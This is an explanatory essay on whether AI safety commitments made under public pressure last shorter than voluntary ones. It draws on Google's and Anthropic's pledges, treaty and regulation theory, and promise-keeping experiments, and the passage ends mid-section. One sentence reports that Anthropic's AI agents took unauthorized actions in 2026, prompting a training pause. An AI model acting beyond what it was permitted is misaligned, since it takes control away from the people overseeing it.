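# How long AI safety commitments last when public pressure, not conviction, produced them

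## What counts as pressure, conviction and durability

A commitment is any public statement, legally binding or not, by a company or government that it will or will not do something. Since 2018, AI companies and governments have made many commitments about how they will build, test and use artificial intelligence, some after protests, scandals or official demands and others before anyone outside had asked. People who rely on these commitments have reason to wonder whether the ones made under pressure fail sooner.

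In June 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract. By mid-2026 it had gone back on that promise, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety.

In September 2023 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, pledged to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. No scandal or official had forced it to make the pledge, which it dropped in February 2026.

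Both promises failed, but the one that followed protests lasted more than five years, while the other lasted 29 months. Two cases settle very little, but they suggest that sincerity at the start is not enough to make a promise last, and that the definitions of "forced" and "lasted" matter a good deal.

### Safety frameworks and pause pledges

A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that had followed by early 2026.

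The frameworks use if-then rules. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as enough biology to help someone build a weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must put stricter safeguards in place against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic calls each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. When it announced a rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had spelled out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

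In a pause pledge, a company promises that if a model is ready before its safeguards, it will stop developing or releasing the model until the safeguards are ready too. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original wording, which said that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The word "implicitly" left room for argument about how firm the pledge ever was.

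Anthropic's commitment also had an escape clause, wording that lets the maker of a commitment set it aside under stated conditions. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

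### Evidence of motive

A commitment is pressure-driven if its maker would probably not have made it at that time without protest, scandal, bad publicity or an official demand. It is conviction-driven if the people behind it thought it right or necessary and would have made it even if nobody had asked. Both definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, which no one can observe, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, some of it much better than the rest.

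Dates are the easiest evidence to find. Google's employees signed their petition in April 2018, dozens of workers resigned in May, and the company published its principles on 7 June, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. That sequence fits pressure about as well as any could. But CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that the company had been working on a patchwork of policies on these questions for years, so the petition may have determined only the timing of Google's promise. A company that expects a protest can also publish its principles before the protest starts, which makes the commitment look more voluntary than it was.

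Costs that a company bore before anyone asked are stronger evidence. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, distinguishes four ways in which a promise can cost its maker something:

- Tying hands: the company commits itself in public, so that backing down will hurt its reputation.
- Sunk costs: it pays at the start, for instance by building a testing facility.
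- Installment costs: it takes on payments that fall due later, such as verification it must keep up over time.
- Reducible costs: it pays up front but can earn the money back, as it might with research into models that people can interpret.

Most AI safety commitments are hand-tying commitments. These are the weakest evidence of motive, because a company in the middle of a scandal can publish a set of principles as easily as a company that believes in them. The evidence of conviction is somewhat better for Anthropic, which held back its first Claude model until another company had released something comparable, before it had any pause pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, though he is not a neutral source.

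Internal documents would be better evidence still, but outsiders seldom see them. For the pause pledge, the nearest substitute is Anthropic's own account of what it had hoped for in 2023. It wanted its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and rivals to copy the policy. It also hoped that the thresholds would build agreement about the risks, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company. The account doesn't mention protest or official demands. But Anthropic published it two and a half years later, in the same post that announced the rewrite, so it is weaker evidence than a memo from 2023 would be.

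Another way to judge whether pressure produced a promise is to compare the promise with what was demanded. Anthropic's policy went further than the voluntary commitments that it and six other companies had made to the White House two months earlier, in July 2023. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the White House text did not explicitly say how the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's dangerous behavior) should affect the decision to release it. Anthropic's policy tied release to tests and added a pledge to pause. Anthropic didn't need to go that far to satisfy the White House, so the pledge looks less like a response to officials than the dates alone suggest. Google was more careful to limit what it gave up. In the same document that ruled out weapons, it said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity,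 training, recruitment and search and rescue, and would look for more such work.

### Mixed motives

Most commitments mix pressure and conviction, and sometimes the evidence conflicts. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Amodei called the decision proactive (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But earlier that month more than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

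The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Anthropic offered only to try a 14-day wait before using a new model in that way. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", but the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. An observer could cite evidence that the delay came from conviction, pressure or business interest.

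It seems better to treat motive as a matter of degree. Let *p* be the chance that a company makes a certain commitment in a certain year, given the pressure it actually faced, and let *q* be the chance that it would have done so without pressure. Assuming that pressure never makes a company less likely to commit, it explains roughly (*p* − *q*)/*p* of the commitment. For example, using invented numbers, if Google had a 90% chance of renouncing weapons in 2018 with the petition and a 15% chance without it, pressure explains about five-sixths of the promise. Nobody can measure *q*, so we have to estimate it from dates, early costs, documents and comparisons between the commitment and the demand.

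A high *q* does not prove conviction, because companies also make promises for commercial benefit. Amodei openly describes this incentive in what he calls the "Race to the Top". He says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, an unprompted commitment can bring in staff and sales, and the company may lose interest in it once it no longer does. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues more generally that the meaning of a company's signal depends on the information it conveys and the behavior it rewards. An unprompted commitment therefore shows that a company acted before anyone asked, but conviction needs separate evidence.

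### Three measures of durability

Durability is how long a commitment stays in force, keeps its content and is obeyed even when that disadvantages those who made it. A commitment can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The Responsible Scaling Policy has never lapsed, and version 3.4 has been in effect since 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). But checking only whether the policy still exists would miss changes to its content. The pause pledge has gone, and in May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote on ASL-3 security, a change that Anthropic (2026) describes as a minor revision. The old footnote excused the company from protecting against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excused it from protecting against any insider who was sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

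A company can also break a commitment without changing its text. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it found that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged the risk minimal. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. That change is more telling than the short delay, because it brought the rule into line with the company's conduct, and anyone who later checked against the new rule would find nothing wrong.

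A company can also pause when no pledge requires it to. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks after its AI agents had taken unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This is roughly what one would have hoped for from the old pause pledge. But follow-through means doing what a commitment says, and that pledge was no longer in force. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which also leaves it free to continue.

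### Why a raw comparison misleads

Someone who sorted every AI commitment by motive and counted how many years each one lasted would learn little about how motive affects durability.

The way campaigners and officials choose their targets can create selection bias. If they go after the companies least willing to act, pressure-driven commitments will have a bad record because of who made them, and the same companies might have broken promises they made freely just as fast. The bias can also run the other way, because campaigners may well prefer companies that care what they think. Anthropic, for example, earned the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, and four months later it had protesters at its door.

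Promises also differ in how much they change behavior. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) examine why states mostly obey treaties even when nobody enforces them. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still make few mistakes if it switches from Mahler to Haydn. Similarly, states may comply because they sign easy treaties. Compliance rates don't measure a treaty's "depth", which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

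Downs and colleagues use a model to show why an agreement's depth matters. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them, and each punishes cheating by abandoning the deal for a time. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of ending cooperation forever can sustain a cut of at most about 37%. Shallow agreements can therefore survive with hardly any enforcement, so their survival doesn't show that deeper ones would last.

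Pledges made under pressure may be shallow in this way, since a company under pressure wants to give up as little as it can. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies agreed to release model weights, the files that make up a trained model, "only when intended". Ee and O'Brien note that the announcement gave no details on how a company should decide. Short of a leak or a theft, it is hard to see how anyone could break that promise, and it could last indefinitely without changing anything. But pledges made from conviction have a similar problem, because a company that promises what it already meant to do gives up little by keeping its word, at least until its plans change. So it is not obvious which group's pledges the bias makes look more durable.

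Some commitments have never been tested. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 requirements at reasonable cost, and that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, whose requirements it expected to be very hard to meet alone. Most of the pause pledge's 29 months are therefore weak evidence of whether the company would have paused at great expense. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely. Durability is better measured in occasions when keeping the promise was difficult than in years, and for many AI commitments the number of known occasions is zero or one.

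Finally, fiercer competition may affect every company at once. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pause pledges, some of them citing what competitors might do. If competition ends promises made under public pressure and promises made from conviction alike, a real difference in motive could fail to show up in how long they lasted. A fair test would compare promises of similar depth, from similar companies, under similar strain. The AI record is too short to supply many such pairs, so experiments, treaties and the pledges of older industries are also worth examining.

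### Main AI commitments, 2018 to 2026

- 7 June 2018: Google publishes its AI principles, including the promise not to build AI for weapons.
- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect, with a pause pledge.
- Late 2023 to mid-2024: OpenAI and then Google DeepMind adopt safety frameworks.
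- May 2024: AI companies at a summit in Seoul promise governments that they will publish safety frameworks.
- By February 2026: California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most capable models to publish such frameworks.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic replaces its pause pledge with public safety goals and regular risk reports.
- 29 September 2026: Six AI companies and President Trump sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported the next day.
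- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces the delay to its next model and the trial of a 14-day wait.

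## Theories of why the motive behind a promise could affect how long it lasts

The argument that pressure-driven commitments are fragile has four premises:

1. The company made the promise mainly because of outside pressure, so that pressure is also its main reason for keeping it.
2. Public attention moves on and the pressure fades.
3. The cost of keeping the promise stays the same or rises.
4. Nothing replaces the pressure as a reason to comply.

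If all four premises are true, the promise eventually does the company more harm than good, and the company drops it, weakens it or stops following it. Commitments made from conviction last longer only if conviction fades more slowly than pressure. None of this is obviously wrong, but the fourth premise is easy to overlook and is probably the weakest.

### Compliance, identification and internalization

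The first premise relies on a difference between doing what others want and agreeing with them. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, looks back on a theory that he developed as a young psychologist in the 1950s. He distinguishes three ways in which people accept influence from someone else:

- Compliance: they go along to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. They tend to keep it up only while the other party can observe them.
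- Identification: they go along to maintain a relationship that matters to their sense of who they are, such as membership in a group they admire. They keep it up while that relationship is on their minds, even if nobody is watching.
- Internalization: they go along because the behavior fits their own values. They tend to keep it up whenever those values are relevant.

Kelman tested the theory on Black college freshmen, who each heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker had control over things the students wanted, another was attractive, a third was credible, and the fourth, included for comparison, had none of these qualities. The students then filled out three questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker only on their minds, and one with neither. The powerful speaker's influence depended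 on surveillance, the attractive speaker's on the students having him in mind, and the credible speaker's on neither.

In an earlier experiment, Kelman gave seventh-graders a message about comic books that went against their views, then had them write essays on the subject. He strongly encouraged some of them to side with the message and offered them an attractive, guaranteed reward for doing so. He left others much freer to choose. The first group conformed more in their essays, but the second group changed their minds more.

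Neither experiment asked anyone to keep a difficult promise, and students' opinions are very different from a company's policies. Still, the theory suggests that a company that is merely complying would keep the parts of a promise that outsiders can check, such as publishing a safety framework, and neglect the parts they can't, such as how hard its testers try to find dangerous abilities. A company that adopted a framework because it wanted to belong among the responsible developers might keep it through a lull in press coverage, but perhaps not after the other developers had abandoned theirs.

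Kelman wrote that internalized behavior can lose to competing values and to the demands of a situation, and that people give it up if they come to think something else would serve their values better. He also found it more flexible than the other kinds. A company that believes in its promise might therefore rewrite it sooner than one that only wants to avoid trouble, because the second company has good reason to leave the text alone and ignore it.

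### Fading attention

The usual reference for the second premise is the "issue-attention cycle", which Anthony Downs (not the Downs who compared treaties to school orchestras) described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, only some experts and interest groups worry about an existing problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become confident that the problem can be solved fairly quickly. In the third stage, they realize that a solution would be very expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and by that time another issue is usually alarming the public. In the final stage, the problem receives only occasional bursts of attention.

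Companies are most likely to make promises under pressure in the second stage, when the public is most alarmed and few people have worked out what a solution would cost. These promises could be too ambitious to last through the third stage, although a company under pressure also has reason to promise as little as it can.

Downs thought that only some issues go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority much more than the majority, have causes that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack intrinsic excitement, at least after a while. AI fits this description only in part. Many people benefit from AI products, and few have yet suffered from the severe risks that safety frameworks address, but the subject is exciting and a new incident can easily put it back in the news. Downs based the cycle on his impressions rather than measurements, though scholars of financial regulation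 have described a similar "regulatory sine curve" in the strictness of enforcement after a scandal.

### Promises that head off a law

A company can also act in anticipation of pressure. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who could seek regulation, but only through the effort of entering politics. Firms can restrain themselves just enough that campaigning for regulation is no longer worth that effort.

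Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict pollution law would be worth 10 to consumers and that campaigning for it would cost them 6. If the firms do nothing, consumers gain 4 by campaigning. But if the firms voluntarily provide half of what the law would achieve, the law would add only 5, less than the cost of the campaign, so consumers don't campaign. The firms have then avoided the strict law by giving up half of what it would have cost them.

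There is some evidence that firms behave this way. Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation and found that a greater threat led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals.

Firms keep this kind of promise to avoid a law that might otherwise follow, though it looks voluntary because nobody has demanded it yet. They have to keep it as long as such a law remains possible, even in years when nobody is protesting. If an election brings in a legislature that would never pass one, they can save money by breaking the promise. How long the promise lasts therefore depends less on how many people are paying attention than on whether those people could still get a law passed.

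A promise can weaken the threat of regulation behind it. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programs by firms dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter environmental rules, most strongly when every company in an industry took part. In the invented example, if the activists then stopped campaigning and their organizations shrank, so that a new campaign would cost 8 instead of 6, the firms could cut their contribution from 5 to 3 without risking a law or openly breaking their promise.

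### What can take the place of pressure

Downs himself gave two reasons to doubt that forced commitments must lapse. A problem that was once prominent can "sporadically recapture public interest", and the institutions and programs that governments create at the height of concern "almost always persist". One example he mentions is the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up early in the War on Poverty. It still existed in 1972, when poverty was no longer a central issue. Many of its programs had done well, though it had far too little money to reduce poverty decisively.

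*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea by counting each time the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization from 1933 to 1982, a total of 2,071 changes. Activity came in waves. In environmental policy, for example, 67% of the changes came in the 1970s and early 1980s. But in the five policy areas that allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

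That is an imperfect measure of durability, because it counts abolitions as activity and the government may have become busier over those fifty years. Peters and Hogwood's explanation is more useful here than the number. By the time interest declines, an agency has staff who want to keep their jobs and their say over how the work is done, and clients whose benefits are now real rather than hypothetical. How long a policy lasts therefore depends heavily on whether the public discovers its costs before the government acts or afterwards, when the agency is already there to defend it.

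To keep a promise about safety testing, a company may hire testers, make their results part of its release schedule and sign up customers who expect to see those results. Some of the staff may come to believe in the work even if the executives who hired them only wanted to calm a scandal. These people can keep doing their jobs without continued public pressure.

Federal agencies usually have a law and a budget behind them, and removing either takes some effort in Congress. A chief executive, by contrast, can often dissolve a safety team without asking anyone outside the company. Forced commitments therefore seem likely to create defenders in both settings, but weaker ones in companies.

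### Why sincere promises fail

A promise made from conviction can also fail. The people who believed in it may leave, or a competitor may make it too expensive to keep. Less obviously, it can fail even if its maker's values never change.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it looks best in advance but is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. People would stay away if they believed the government would never pay for dams and levees. But they know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build, and the government builds the dams even if it had promised not to. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* calls this kind of promise "cheap talk".

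In the two-period version of the argument, S stands for how well things turn out by the government's own lights. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, where x₁ depends partly on what people expect π₂ to be. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public responds. Seen from the start, the best second-period policy satisfies

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

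The last term, in square brackets, is the effect of the expected policy on what people did in the first period. Once the second period arrives, x₁ is in the past and can't be changed. A government that is free to choose again therefore ignores that term, sets the rest to zero and usually arrives at a different policy. Kydland and Prescott emphasize that this happens even though the government considers the whole future at every step. It changes policy because nothing makes it honor the expectations it created earlier.

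A pause pledge has much the same structure. It can help a company right away by attracting researchers who care about safety and making officials less eager to regulate. When the time comes to pause, the company has already had most of those benefits. It still has the safety reasons for pausing, and perhaps its reputation to protect, but it must now weigh them against losing sales and its lead. It could easily decide not to pause, even if its values haven't changed since it made the promise.

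Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, considers a different case, in which people's preferences do change and they expect the change. Someone who expects to be tempted by the late movie can ask for a hotel room without a television. That works better than resolving not to watch, because the person will want to watch when it is time to keep the resolution. Companies have a similar problem, because the executives who must keep a promise may literally be different people from the ones who made it.

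The remedy is to give up the freedom to choose again. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that his limit is $16,000. Saying so achieves little. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. His claim is now true, because any higher price would cost him more in total than the house is worth to him.

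The seller can try to get around the bet by paying the third party to release the buyer. Most AI pledges are even easier to escape, because the company that made the promise can release itself. Schelling points out that reputation can also hold someone to a promise, but only if the public can see both the promise and whether they kept it. He argues that loopholes and vague limits weaken a threat. They presumably weaken a promise too. A legal obligation is stronger. Schelling writes that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", because nobody would lend to a company that they couldn't take to court.

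The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on Kydland and Prescott's work explains that binding a government to rigid rules can stop it from responding to unexpected events. Several countries dealt with this by handing monetary policy to independent central banks with a fixed goal of stable prices. An AI company could similarly give an outside body the power to stop a launch.

It is also not always clear that people should stick to their earlier decision. Schelling admits that he is hardly impartial about people who won't get out of bed, because he writes only when he is awake. A company that revises a promise may be giving in to temptation or may have learned something, and Anthropic's revision of its pause pledge could be read either way.

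### An invented example

A small calculation can show how much the outcome depends on each of these forces. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that a firm keeps a commitment in year *t* as long as

V + P/2ᵗ + L ≥ C

V is the strength of the firm's conviction, P is the initial pressure, L is the exit cost (what the firm would lose by abandoning the commitment) and C is the cost of keeping it. Pressure halves every year, while conviction and exit cost stay the same. The pressured firm has V = 1 and P = 12, and the convinced firm has V = 6 and P = 0. At first, neither has any exit cost.

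The middle columns of the table give the left side of the inequality, the firm's total reason to comply. The second-to-last column gives the cost if it is fixed at 4, and the last column gives it if it rises by 1 a year.

| Year | Pressured firm, L = 0 | Convinced firm, L = 0 | Pressured firm, L = 5 | Fixed cost | Rising cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 6 | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
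| 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 6 | 6.75 | 4 | 8 |

If the cost of keeping the promise is fixed, the pressured firm quits in year 3 and the convinced firm never quits, which is the case most favorable to the fragility argument. If the cost rises, as it might when competition gets fiercer, the pressured firm quits in year 2 and the convinced firm in year 3, so motive makes a difference of only one year. If the pressured firm also has an exit cost of 5, it stays until year 4, longer than the convinced firm.

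That reversal depends on only one of the firms having an exit cost. If the convinced firm also had L = 5, it would last until year 8. In practice, it is hard to say which kind of promise is harder to abandon. A company that gave in to a very public campaign may have more people watching for it to break its promise, but a company that means what it says has less to fear from signing a contract or allowing outside inspections.

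The results also depend heavily on the assumption that pressure halves each year. With the cost fixed at 4 and no exit cost, the pressured firm would keep its promise until year 5 if a second scandal as big as the first occurred in year 2. The convinced firm's record depends on its conviction never weakening. If V fell by 1 a year, perhaps because the founders were leaving, that firm would break its promise in year 3 even at a fixed cost, the same year as the pressured firm did without a second scandal.

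Finally, the forces probably affect one another, which the formula ignores by adding them together. Pressure can lead to a law, and staff hired to satisfy a company's critics can make a promise harder to abandon, so some of P may turn into L before P fades. Conviction can also turn into L if a company makes a promise hard to break while it still believes in it.

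## Experiments on free and demanded promises

Experiments can directly test one part of the theory: whether a demanded promise is weaker from the start. They produce many promises under the same rules, some volunteered and some requested.

Most of these experiments use a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. If players cared only about money, talking beforehand would be useless, because everyone would promise to cooperate and nobody would believe the promises.

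### Promises on a game show

*Promises and cooperation* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2010) studies a Dutch television show that ended with such a game. Two finalists each made a short speech, then chose to share or grab a prize. If both shared, they got half each. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. An earlier draft, *A Public Dilemma* (2006), covers all 69 episodes, with 138 finalists. The median prize was €1,683, more than a typical Dutch employee took home in a month.

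About 40% of the players volunteered a promise to share, and they were 50 percentage points more likely to share than those who didn't. The presenter sometimes asked players outright whether they would share, and nearly all of them said yes, but those promises didn't predict whether they would. Belot and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to lie unprompted but lie easily when they feel forced to answer.

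The best-known evidence that demanded promises are worth less than volunteered ones depends on only 19 demanded promises. A companion paper, *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012), reports that 26% of the players who made one went on to share, or about five people. The draft estimates that a demanded promise lowered the chance of sharing by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 15, so the true effect could be as large as 25 or 30 points in either direction. The draft does, however, reject the hypothesis that demanded and volunteered promises were equally informative.

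The gap between 73% for volunteers and 26% for the players the presenter asked can arise even if being asked does no harm. He asked only players who had finished their speeches without promising anything, which excluded most of those who were keen to promise. If he had asked all 138 players before their speeches, everyone had said yes, and the question had changed nobody's behavior, players would have kept 43% of the demanded promises, because 43% of them shared overall.

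A fairer comparison is between the players the presenter asked for a promise and those who neither volunteered one nor were asked, of whom 28% shared. The presenter told the researchers that he asked mainly when the program had time left, and the two groups looked similar in other respects. This is close to a natural experiment, and a demanded promise made almost no difference to whether players shared. Comparing volunteers with silent players is much less fair, since the volunteers chose to speak up. Van de Ven (2010), one of the three researchers, warns in *Beloofd is beloofd* that this comparison shows only a correlation.

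The companion paper reports a result that favors demanding promises anyway. The researchers showed episodes to 169 people, mostly students, and asked them to estimate each player's chance of sharing before and after the speeches. The viewers couldn't tell true volunteered promises from false ones. They did better with demanded promises. Their average estimate rose from 43% to 53% when the promise was true and fell from 56% to 52% when it was false. It may be harder to lie convincingly when answering a surprise question. But the true promises came from about five players, so this result is weak evidence at most.

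### Promises that a partner requests

In *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, Ismayilov and Potters (2017) used a trust game in which player A could ask player B for a promise. A could end the game at once, leaving both with €5, or trust B. If A trusted B, B could take €14 and leave A with nothing, or cooperate by taking €10 and rolling a die that gave A a five-in-six chance of €12.

In 30 of the pairs analyzed, only B could write a message before the game. In another 84 pairs, A wrote first and B replied. A asked B to promise or to cooperate in 61 of those 84 pairs, and B promised in 58 of the 61. The table compares how often people cooperated in the two studies.

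| What the player said | Dutch game show | Ismayilov and Potters |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered a promise | 73% of 45 | 51% of 35 |
| Promised when asked | 26% of 19 | 50% of 58 |
| Made no promise | 28% of 74 | 22% of 18 (none of them asked) |

In the laboratory, people kept promises that a partner had requested about as often as promises they had volunteered. The sample is again small, so the data are compatible with a difference of about 20 points in either direction, but not with one as large as that on the show.

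The most obvious difference between the designs is that a partner, unlike a presenter, has a stake in the answer. B can also infer from a partner's request that A is willing to rely on a promise. The order of events seems at least as important. In the laboratory, A asked before B could volunteer, so many of those who promised on request would have promised anyway. The two studies can therefore both be right, and neither necessarily shows that pressure makes people feel free to break their word.

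Ismayilov and Potters also tested two theories about guilt. If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, B should have kept requested promises more often than free ones, because B knew that A trusted the requested ones more. If people feel less guilty about breaking a promise someone extracted from them, B should have kept requested promises less often. B kept both kinds about equally often, and the researchers suspect the two effects roughly cancelled out.

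Of the players who received a promise they had requested, 86% trusted B, compared with 60% of those who received a volunteered one. The requested promises were no more reliable, so asking mostly made players more confident. Officials who announce that companies have agreed to their demands could easily become overconfident in the same way.

### Whether a free promise changes behavior

A volunteered promise could make someone cooperate, or it could just be a sign that they would have cooperated anyway. The second explanation alone would be enough to explain the 50-point gap on the show. Which one is true matters a lot for companies, because persuading a reluctant company to "volunteer" a promise would achieve nothing if promises only reveal what companies already intend.

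The Amsterdam experiment provides some evidence on this because the researchers, not the players, decided which pairs could exchange messages in both directions. Letting A write first raised the share of B players who promised from 70% to 86% but did not raise cooperation, so the additional promises seem to have been empty. Cooperation was 44% with two-way messages and 50% without them, a difference that could well be chance.

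Other experiments suggest that free communication does change behavior. Ismayilov and Potters reprint results from the economists Charness and Dufwenberg, whose trust game they copied. With no messages, 44% of B players cooperated. When B could write anything, 67% did. When B could send only a blank sheet or a prewritten promise, 58% did. More people sent the prewritten promise than wrote their own (85% against 57%), but fewer of them kept it (61% against 75%). With between 42 and 48 B players in each group, these differences are rough. They suggest that people are more likely to keep a promise they word themselves, which is a reason for some doubt about pledges that a government drafts and several companies sign.

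But talking may matter more than promising. Van de Ven describes an experiment by Bohnet and Frey in which 12% of people cooperated when anonymous, 23% when they could see each other and 78% when they could also talk. Besides promises, conversation creates sympathy and expectations, and a press release probably creates much less of either.

A freely made promise likely has some effect of its own, but a smaller one than the raw gap between people who volunteer promises and people who don't.

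### Conditional and vague promises

Players who plan to defect can also choose their words. *Malleable Lies* (2019) examined statements on *Golden Balls*, a British show in which two finalists chose to split or steal a jackpot averaging more than $20,000. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler had found in *Split or Steal?* (2012) that 53% of the show's 574 finalists chose to split.

*Malleable Lies* proposes that people dislike lying but mind it less if they can later claim that they told the truth. It classifies statements by whether they say what the player will do (explicit) or only hint at it (implicit), and by whether they depend on the other player's choice (conditional) or not (unconditional). A player who steals after saying "I will split" has plainly lied, but one who said "I came here to split" can claim a change of mind, and one who said "I will split if you split" can claim to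 have expected the other player to steal.

Players whose statements were conditional or implicit cooperated less. In an earlier version of the study, in Turmunkh's *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas* (2017), players who made an explicit, unconditional statement were 22 percentage points more likely to split. Those who made an implicit but unconditional statement were 12 points more likely to split, and conditional statements did not predict whether a player would split.

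A conditional promise can be sincere, since many people are willing to cooperate only if others do. If players had meant their promises this way, their choices should have depended on what they could expect from their opponents. Van den Assem and colleagues found little sign of this, even though opponents' promises predicted their behavior well.

An escape clause like Anthropic's also makes a promise conditional on what rivals do. On this evidence, people should give such a promise less weight than an unconditional one. The clause may not cause the company to break its word, though, because a company that already doubts it will comply has more reason to want one, just as players who planned to steal had more reason to make their promises conditional.

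A condition attached to a promise does less damage if others can check whether it has been met. On *Golden Balls* both players chose at the same moment, so neither could know whether the other had met the condition. In a repeated game, players find out after every round. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) examined a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which some people played with an AI system. Players who had stated a rule of conditional cooperation followed it in 94% to 98% of the cases that tested it, but they carried out threats to punish in only half. The rules came up in the games with AI players, so the rates may not hold between people. By the same reasoning, an escape clause should do less damage if an outside auditor must trigger it than if a company can trigger it by announcing that its rivals are reckless.

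People can also escape a seemingly strict promise by being vague. In *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026) found that an honesty oath greatly increased truth-telling in a communication game. Those who broke the oath avoided detectable lies and became ambiguous instead. This is some evidence that formal promises can affect behavior, even when somebody else supplies the wording. It also suggests checking AI safety commitments for redefined terms and missing details, which let a company retreat without openly contradicting itself.

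### Obedience weeks later

In all these games, players make their promises and choices in a single session. The classic experiment on what happens after the pressure ends used a toy robot.

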